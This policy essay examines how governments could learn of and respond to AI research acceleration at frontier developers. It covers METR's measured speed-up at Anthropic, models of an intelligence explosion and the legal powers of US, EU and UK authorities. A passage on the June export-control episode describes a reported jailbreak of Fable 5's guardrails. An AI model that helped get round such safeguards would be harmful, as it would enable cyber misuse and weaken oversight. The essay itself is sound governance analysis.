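METR's work at Anthropic shows that a small outside team can detect an acceleration that people relying on public data would miss. The study took 11 weeks, and in that time Anthropic, moving at twice the normal rate, advanced as far as it ordinarily would in about five months. Much of the 11 weeks would have gone into understanding the company's data for the first time, so an embedded evaluator who stayed on could probably repeat the analysis much faster whenever a new model finished training.

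METR could do the work only because Anthropic invited it, and a company that wanted to hide an acceleration would presumably not have invited anyone. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

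Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it. Readers who can't see it have to rely on METR's judgement.

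McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. Neither reason rules out giving CAISI the full report in confidence and publishing the redacted version.

A contract or a law could require the evaluator to send the government its unredacted results whenever the range of its estimate included a doubling. Nobody would have to declare that a company had crossed a threshold. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times would have met that condition. If METR had its estimate by the time it finished work at Anthropic on 29 October, CAISI could have received the evidence that day, 12 days before Anthropic told investors that it considered its threshold reached.

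## How much time a notification would leave

The value of a 12-day head start depends on how fast the company is progressing. In those 12 days, a company progressing at twice the normal rate gains 12 days on a rival progressing at the normal rate. At ten times the normal rate, it gains 108 days, or about three and a half months.

### What each delay costs

Four delays reduce the time a notification would leave. The company has to recognise that its research has sped up, and then report it. Officials have to decide what to do, and their decision has to take effect, for example when evaluators arrive or a waiting period begins. Suppose the company takes six weeks to recognise the change and two to report it, officials take three weeks to decide, and their decision takes two more to take effect. The total is 13 weeks, or a quarter of a year. The six weeks assumed for recognition is less than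 the time Anthropic took in the autumn of 2026, which was about seven weeks.

To see how much the developer's lead grows in the quarter, let *r* be its speed as a multiple of the normal rate, and assume that its rivals stay at the normal rate. (Economists use the same letter for a different quantity, the returns to research effort.) In *t* months the developer makes *r* × *t* months of normal progress while its rivals make *t*, so its lead grows by (*r* − 1) × *t* months.

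| Developer's speed | Lead gained in one month | Lead gained in three months | Lead gained in six months | Advantage in effective scale after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 1.7-fold |
| *r* = 4 | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months | 5.2-fold |
| *r* = 10 | 9 months | 27 months | 54 months | 140-fold |

The last column assumes, as in Anthropic's example, that effective scale normally grows 9-fold a year.

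If the research keeps speeding up, each later week adds more to the company's lead than an earlier one. Suppose *r* is 1.5 during the six weeks of recognition, 2 during the two weeks of reporting and 3 during the five weeks that officials need. The lead grows by 3, 2 and 10 weeks, or 15 in total. Recognition takes nearly half the time but accounts for only a fifth of the gain, while the government's delay accounts for two-thirds. A response that brings the company back to the normal rate stops the lead from growing, but the company keeps the lead it already has.

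### The gaps between developers

The effect of a quarter's delay depends on the existing lead. If a model typically spends seven weeks at the top of a capability index such as Epoch's before a rival's model passes it, a quarter's delay at *r* = 2 would extend that lead by 13 weeks, to about 20. The lead would grow to 46 weeks at *r* = 4 and to 124 weeks, or well over two years, at *r* = 10. A company that keeps its best model internal may start further ahead than such an index shows.

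The gap between countries is wider. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months. A three-month delay would extend that lead to 11 months at *r* = 2 and to 35 months at *r* = 10.

These figures are too high if rivals also accelerate. When a rival moves at *q* times the normal rate, the developer gains only (*r* − *q*) × *t* months. For example, a company at twice the normal rate gains 6.5 weeks a quarter on a rival at 1.5 times the normal rate, compared with 13 weeks on a rival at the normal rate.

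Ideas also leak through departing staff, published papers, theft and the copying of released models. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If that lag held, no company could stay more than four months ahead of open models, although at *r* = 10 those months would contain more than three years of ordinary progress. But the lag may grow. Stix and colleagues expect automated research to produce a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading companies are best able to pull away. They also expect companies to release less in order to protect their advantage, which would leave rivals less to copy.

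The formula also treats *r* as fixed, but a shortage of computing power might lower it, or the improved models might raise it.

### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic in October 2026 is the best available measurement of *r*. *r* will fall, hold steady or rise depending on how quickly the automated workforce grows compared with how quickly improvements get harder to find.

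*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines this question for AI systems that could do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. It compares how fast software improved in several fields with how fast the number of researchers grew. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers had doubled every 20 months, each doubling of researchers would have produced 1.33 doublings of efficiency. Eth and Davidson concluded that each doubling of research effort probably produces more than one doubling of efficiency, in which case progress would accelerate without more chips.

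Today's systems do only part of the research, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

- the returns to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year;
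- the gain in capabilities from more efficient algorithms, which is about 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch's index;
- the extra research effort that a more capable model provides, which nobody has measured well.

For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must add more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. Staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach 15 per cent a point.

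They also think that the return per point has been rising, so the result may already be out of date. By October, Anthropic's employees estimated their productivity gain at about twelvefold. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would exceed 15 per cent a point if the company's models had gained fewer than eight points between the two polls. These informal polls can't show that the feedback has become self-sustaining, because research also needs chips and so research effort grows less than staff productivity. But they are a reason to repeat the calculation often.

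This finding is compatible with METR's measurement, because AI tools could give a company a single large boost that doubles its pace and then levels off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* distinguishes fast progress from self-sustaining progress with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvement larger than itself. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. A government therefore can't tell from *r* = 2 alone whether a company's lead will grow steadily or is about to grow much faster.

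Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the economics paper, call their calibration very loose in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They list many possible bottlenecks, including data, chips and skills that do not carry over between tasks, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### How fast progress could become

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what would happen after a company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They expect software progress to jump immediately to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional computing power. Because they hold computing power fixed in the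 simulation, the median jump of 8 means an *r* of 4.

Davidson and Houlden then let the feedback run until software approached its physical limits, which they guess are 6 to 16 years of progress away. In about 60 per cent of simulations, at least three years of total AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20 per cent at least ten years did. In about 40 per cent, three years of progress took four months, an average *r* of 9. At that rate, a three-month delay adds two years to the lead. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to check the work. They have little confidence in the exact numbers but more in the rough range, in which progress could easily be three times as fast, might be ten times as fast, and would be 30 times as fast only after a major change in how people build AI.

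Chan and colleagues also start from full automation, but leave out the initial jump. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, as it does now, and each later doubling takes less time than the last. The pace triples in about a year and reaches ten times its starting level after about 17 months. A three-month delay at the beginning would add almost nothing to the lead, but between months 14 and 17 the company would make about 18 months of ordinary software progress.

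Both results assume that a large number of weaker researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this assumption, arguing that no number of first-year students would do better research than an outstanding scientist. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work each chip does. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, while if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

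Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and efficiency mainly from the fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a science test. Both values must exceed 1, and he estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent range for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence.

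| Work | Situation | Finding | Treatment of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment | Anthropic in October 2026 | *r* of about 1.9 | Grows as it actually did |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Research partly automated, as now | About 9% more research effort per index point, against 15% needed | Fixed |
| Eth and Davidson | Research fully automated | Progress probably accelerates | Fixed, with possible workarounds |
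| Davidson and Houlden | Research fully automated | Average *r* of at least 3 for a year in about 60% of simulations, and at least 10 in about 20% | Fixed, and extra labour helps less and less |
| Chan and colleagues | Research fully automated | Software progress ten times as fast after about 17 months, if returns hold | Fixed, and never a bottleneck |
| Tadepalli | Automation spreading task by task | Self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations | Fixed, leaving out the needs of training and experiments |

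Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the second column. Feedback can be too weak today but become strong enough once AI does all the work, so Cunningham and colleagues do not contradict Davidson and Houlden.

Other differences come from the data. Most estimates of the returns to research come from years in which companies were also buying many more chips. Some of the progress that analysts credit to software may have needed those chips, in which case the returns would be lower if the number of chips were fixed. Analysts also have to choose whether to measure the cost of training a model, the cost of running it or its score on an index. These can improve at different speeds, and only the cost of running a model directly determines how many automated researchers a company can afford.

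Researchers' forecasts divide at the same point. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR dates from October 2025. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would progress from assistants to autonomous developers, but not on what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who may know more or may be more inclined to believe in their employers' plans.

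### Chips, experiments and training time

The deepest dispute is over whether automated researchers would have enough chips for their experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. But those researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of models. If two million researchers shared the chips that now serve a few thousand, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

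Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily a company can replace chips with labour. In their baseline calculation the two are good substitutes, so extra researchers could compensate for scarce chips by designing fewer and better experiments. When they allowed for experiments that have to grow along with the largest models, labour and chips were strong complements, and ten times as many researchers would achieve little without more chips. The same data, which they describe as limited, therefore support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion.

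Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Chan and colleagues point out that this may not help if useful experiments must grow with the next big training run. Suppose each must be at least a hundredth of that run's size. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for everything lets the company run twice as many experiments of the old size. But it also lets the company train a model that would previously have needed twice as much compute, and the experiments for that model must be twice as large, so the number of useful experiments stays the same.

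The reply works if small experiments can predict what will happen at large scale. Researchers already make some such predictions, and automated researchers might learn to make better ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how good these predictions can get, so the value of *r* after full automation is very uncertain.

Training time also limits how quickly a company can produce new generations of models. A large training run can take three months or more, so a company can't produce several in a quarter unless it shortens the runs or keeps improving the same model after its initial training. Either is possible, but if neither works well, the company would usually advance by about one generation during a quarter's delay.

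AI also may not be able to do the hardest parts of research soon. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a version of Claude made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. If a few such tasks can't be automated, the speed of research will still depend on how fast people can do them, even as models do most of the work.

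### When a notice at the threshold is enough

The delay formula can be turned around to show how much time a government has. If officials could accept a gain in the lead of *G* months, the whole process from acceleration to effective response can take *G* ÷ (*r* − 1) months. Suppose they could accept six months:

| Developer's speed | Time before the lead has grown by six months | Time left when a notice arrives after eight weeks |
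|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 6 months | About 4 months |
| *r* = 4 | 2 months | Less than a week |
| *r* = 10 | 20 days | None, because the limit passed 36 days earlier |

A notice at the threshold is therefore enough if *r* stays near 2 and the company recognises the change within weeks. This could well happen while people still direct the research, or if experiments need ever more chips. A notice is also more likely to be enough when several developers accelerate together, since none of them then gains much on the others.

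At *r* = 4, the same notice arrives with almost no time left. A shorter reporting deadline would add at most two weeks, so governments would gain much more time only if they learned of the change before it reached the threshold.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the deadline. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the company's models can do all its research from the first day. If they did so at competitive cost, the company would already pass Anthropic's substitution test. It would pass the acceleration test about a year later, when software progress had tripled, if its computing power kept growing as usual. Less than five months after that, software would be improving at ten times its original pace. If it took eight weeks to recognize and report that the company had passed the acceleration test, officials would have less than three months before software reached the tenfold pace.

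Quarterly reports would show the change sooner than a notice based on the acceleration test. In the same calculation, by month eight software progress is about 70 per cent faster than at the start. Officials would have that figure by month 11 at the latest, while the notice would reach them after month 14. The earlier figure would be less certain, because a smaller speed-up is harder to distinguish from measurement error. But officials could use it to ask questions and prepare, which requires less certainty than restricting a company.

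The reports would have to include the right figures. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, more than all the other inputs combined. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. To track that rate, a developer could report each quarter how much computing power its best internal model needed to reach a fixed score on an unchanged set of research tasks. It could also report how much of its research budget went on running AI researchers, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data. Charnock and colleagues would add internal models' scores on public tests of research and programming skill, though they concede that the best models may soon reach the top scores on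 those tests.

Quarterly reports also become too slow once research moves very fast. To keep the unreported gain below one month, a company would have to report every 30 days at *r* = 2, every ten days at *r* = 4 and about every three days at *r* = 10. Nobody could write or study a full report that often, so at such speeds the government would need someone inside the company who could see the figures as they changed.

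## What governments could do once notified

Someone inside a company could tell officials within hours that its research was speeding up, but officials would still need legal authority to respond. They might want to ask for more information, inspect the company's models and records, penalise it for breaking a rule, or make it stop. Governments have much more power to ask for information than to stop a developer, and their power to stop one mostly concerns selling a model or giving foreigners access to it. The hypothetical company that finds on 1 March 2027 that an unreleased model has doubled its progress may not be doing either.

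### California

The portal for SB 53 reports, which the public can also use, is on the web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES. If the center's staff also read the reports, the readers may know a lot about hacking but have no particular reason to know how fast AI research normally moves.

SB 53 does not expressly allow Cal OES to question a developer, test its models or order it to do anything. The state attorney general can issue subpoenas when investigating a suspected violation and sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. The attorney general might also seek an injunction under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, but a court would have to decide whether that law applies alongside SB 53. Even if it does, the court would probably order the company to file a missing report or follow its own framework, and let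 the research continue.

Among California officials, only the governor has a power that might halt research. Under the California Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when people or property are in extreme peril, and can then commandeer private property in return for payment, which in principle could include a data centre. But it would be hard to argue that there was extreme peril because the rate of progress had doubled if nobody had been hurt, and a company could move the work to chips in another state.

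### The European Commission and the UK

The European Commission has stronger powers on paper. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to provide documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, and the provider must give it access, which may include the source code. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

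The EU's definition of systemic risk also fits a destabilizing lead better than California's definition of catastrophic risk. The EU definition covers foreseeable harm to public security or to society as a whole, without the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that California sets.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. But a model used only inside the company is probably outside the Act, and removing the company's other models from the European market would not stop research in San Francisco. Removing them might even speed up that research by freeing the chips that had served European customers for experiments.

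The UK has no law specifically on frontier models, so the UK AI Security Institute tests them only when developers agree. Voluntary testing can still give the institute early access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the institute and the US government both tested the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5 in the weeks before its release.

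British ministers could use more general laws. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block or impose conditions on takeovers of AI companies, but these powers would not cover faster research alone. In an emergency that threatened serious damage to human welfare, they could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to prohibit particular activities. The regulations would lapse after seven days unless Parliament approved them, and after 30 days even if it did. They might halt work at Google DeepMind's London headquarters for a month, but not work by its American parent.

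### Eighteen days in June

The clearest test of a government's power over a frontier model began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter signed by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

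Anthropic could not identify its users' nationalities at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer within hours. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The dispute concerned cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a version with extra guardrails that made it suitable for the public. The government had received a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting past those guardrails. The report came from Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

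*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports two very different accounts of the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that it could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic also said that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

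Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence from now on, without first making a rule or inviting comments. For authority, it cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

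Neither fitted easily. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the customer receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

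Commerce could reply that a foreign company might ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Access would then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to software sold in machine-readable form. A buyer can sometimes reconstruct the source code, yet the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner machine-readable software inside the United States as an export. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out a more favourable reading, in which officials who feared a leak of cyber capabilities acted cautiously by stopping access first and settling the technical dispute later.

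On 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick to justify the order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026). Five days later a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. That left little for a court to overturn, which made an early ruling on Commerce's powers less likely.

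Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). So the Commerce Department in effect acted as a licensing agency, although Congress had set no standard for approving a model. Gold writes that the affair highlighted the lack of a consistent regulatory framework for AI.

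The White House also got results simply by asking OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said that this should not become the long-term default. It had good reason to agree, since Commerce had just taken a competitor's products off the market.

### Whether the same power would reach an internal model

The June letter did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using either model. If officials had been worried about the company's lead over its own government, the order would have had the wrong effect, because the company kept access while the public, including most officials, lost it.

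Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, which are the technology itself. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Global Sanctions notes that the controls also cover transfers to foreign staff within an organisation. The Commerce Department could therefore probably bar an AI company from letting foreign employees handle an unreleased model's weights, or from copying the weights to a data centre abroad. This would help guard the model against theft after a notification and prevent the company from moving its research beyond the government's reach.

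The law would not stop American citizens and permanent residents from running the same model on chips in Texas. The letter also required a licence for any "transfer (in-country)", but in export law that means a change of user or use within a foreign country, so it would not cover a transfer from one American team to another. It is unclear whether Commerce could even exclude all foreign staff, because a foreign researcher who only sends instructions to the model through an internal interface receives no more of its technology than a customer does.

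Such an order would also slow research less as AI took over more of the work. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are foreign nationals without permanent residence. If people do all the research, barring those 30 removes about 30 per cent of it. If AI agents do 80 per cent, barring them removes about 30 per cent of the remaining fifth, or 6 per cent of the total. The loss could be larger if the agents have to wait for decisions from some of the 30. Rozenshtein warns that the order might also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

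Officials could instead use a company's public models as leverage. A developer that depends on sales might agree to limit its internal research in return for permission to keep selling. A judge might object if Commerce used export controls to obtain something unrelated to exports, but few companies would want to wait months for a ruling with their main products switched off. This approach would not work on a start-up with no customers.

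The penalties are serious enough to make most companies comply with a valid order. PolicyRisk puts the civil maximum at about $377,700 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer. But a wilful violation can lead to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, and the risk of prison would probably deter an executive who might ignore a fine.

A future order might also cause less disruption than the one in June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider controls that check users' nationality. Once companies can do this, Commerce could exclude foreigners without a worldwide shutdown, and might be quicker to issue an order.

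### The supply-chain designation and the Defense Production Act

The federal government had already used another power against Anthropic. In February 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and in June the company was still fighting it in court.

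A designation of this kind can affect what the Pentagon and its contractors buy, but not how a developer uses its own models. If a designation after a notification leads the Pentagon to stop using a company's models, Pentagon staff lose their most direct way of learning what those models can do. Other developers may also fear that a hostile official could use a frank notice against them. A law against punishing companies for what they disclose would reduce that fear, but officials could still retaliate and give other reasons.

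During the same dispute, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its restrictions. This 1950 law provides the broadest federal powers that might apply to internal research. Under Title VII, the president can require reports, issue subpoenas and inspect a company's records and premises where necessary to administer the Act. President Biden used the Act to demand information about powerful models. A president who received a brief notice of a doubling could use the Act to demand the underlying figures.

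Under Title I, the president can make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Suppose the hypothetical company has 60,000 chips doing AI research. The president might order it to use 40,000 of them to find and repair flaws in government software, leaving 20,000 for research. This would slow the research without formally prohibiting it. But Congress wrote Title I to get more production for national defence, so a court might not accept an order whose real purpose was to make a company do less. The president could also use Title I to speed up a favoured developer's work by giving it more chips.

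The Act's main powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them, so government lawyers would first have to check that the powers were still in force.

No federal statute clearly allows officials to order a company to stop using its own model for research. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that lawmakers have proposed creating a general power to shut down a dangerous model. The table shows what each government could do about the unreleased model that doubled its developer's progress.

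| Government | Ask | Inspect | Penalise | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general can issue subpoenas when investigating a violation | No express power to test a model | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Governor's emergency powers, in an extreme case |
| European Commission | Yes, if the AI Act covers the model | Yes, on the same condition | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Can remove models from the EU market, but not halt internal research |
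| UK | By agreement | By agreement | No penalty specific to frontier AI | Emergency regulations, for up to 30 days |
| US federal government | By agreement, or under the Defense Production Act | By agreement, or under the Defense Production Act | Fines and prison for breaking export controls | Can keep foreigners from the weights; no clear power over American staff |

Even a clear power to make a company stop would be difficult to use. Barnett describes two ways to enforce limits on a dangerous model that already exists. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as AI research, on a company's chips, or check that the chips run only approved models. Either method needs equipment and trained people in place beforehand. Without them, officials would have to trust the company's word that it had stopped.

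### Expertise in Washington

The June episode is the best evidence of how well the federal government can judge a claim about a new model. According to Anthropic, testers from the government and elsewhere had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before its release. Officials and the company still disagreed about whether one jailbreak was dangerous. The government had skilled testers but no agreed standard for interpreting the result.

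It then took 18 days to resolve a narrow dispute about one model, even though the company was eager to help examine it. Judging a claim that the pace of research had doubled would involve examining the company's computing budget, its unreleased models and years of past data. Even if that took only 18 days, a developer working at ten times the normal rate would gain 162 days of normal progress on a rival working at the normal rate.

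CAISI would be the natural place for this work, since it already tests models by agreement. But it would need staff who understand research budgets and trend statistics, as well as staff who can break a model's safeguards. Sarma and colleagues warn that no systematic reporting on automation exists, so even the best analysts at CAISI or Cal OES would have little to compare a first notice with.

Rehearsals could reveal some of these problems in advance. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The facilitators reported that races between players were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but found it hard to keep them robust, and that cybersecurity strongly influenced the outcome. These observations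 come from a game about AI races in general and do not show how quickly real officials would respond to a notice.

The AI Futures Project dealt more directly with research automation. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), in which AI systems take over AI research, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. However, the project used them to develop a plausible story rather than to test an agency's procedures.

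An exercise on notification could be much simpler. At nine in the morning, organisers would give a four-page notice to the people at CAISI, Commerce, the White House and Cal OES who would receive a real one. They would record how long recipients took to read it, ask the company a useful question, find a lawyer who could name the relevant statute and reach someone with authority to decide. In some rounds the notice should be a false alarm, so that participants could not do well by reacting strongly every time. Running the exercise twice a year would also check that the telephone numbers still worked.

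### Whether Washington would want to act

The most senior body that might receive a notice is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Officials this senior can reach the president quickly and handle classified information, which would help with an urgent notice.

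iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump assigned the force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, so its members could treat news that an American company had doubled its pace as a success. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will also consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Some of the others may raise concerns that the AI companies do not, but only if they learn what a confidential notice contains.

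Clayton's own office does not regulate companies, so the force would have to act through departments that do. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate its legal work on AI and serve as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Its stated concerns are misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A company would not commit any of these offences just by speeding up its own research. Prosecutors could become involved if someone stole the model or the company lied to investors about it.

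The president has repeatedly refused to slow AI development. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September he said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulation and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. In December, iDNES.cz reported that he still maintained nobody could put the brakes on AI.

Yet three months before that September remark, his administration had cut off foreigners' access to two leading models in a single evening because officials believed that a specific capability might reach an adversary. The response to a notice might therefore depend on which fact the company put first. "Our research is moving twice as fast" could get no response, while "our unreleased model can break into most government networks, and foreign staff have access to it" might lead to an order that night. A company that wanted to avoid attention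 could lead with the first statement and put the second in an appendix.

The administration continues to meet the companies. On 3 December, members of its AI task force discussed the White House accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). At the same meeting, officials repeated their assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. So the federal government can assess a developer's technical discovery and share its view with the industry. But mathematicians can check a discovery in cryptography, while a claim about the pace of research depends on a company's private records.

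### The channel to China

The US government would also have to consider how other countries might react to an American lead. In September 2026 the United States and China added a dialogue on AI to their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as The News International's *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports. They also planned a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the first meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

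In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He still described the alert channel as something they had agreed to establish.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If both countries kept to this, each would have less reason to fear that the other would hand control of its weapons to a rapidly improving model. Both could still use AI to design better weapons.

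Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards. Asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Without a definition, neither side knows what to report. A doubling of the rate of progress would probably not count as a "serious incident", since nothing would have gone wrong from the company's point of view.

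The United States would also have to decide whether to share such news with China. In the days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and China had threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. An official trying to preserve an American lead would hesitate to tell China that the lead was growing. China would have the same reason to stay silent if one of its own companies crossed a threshold first.

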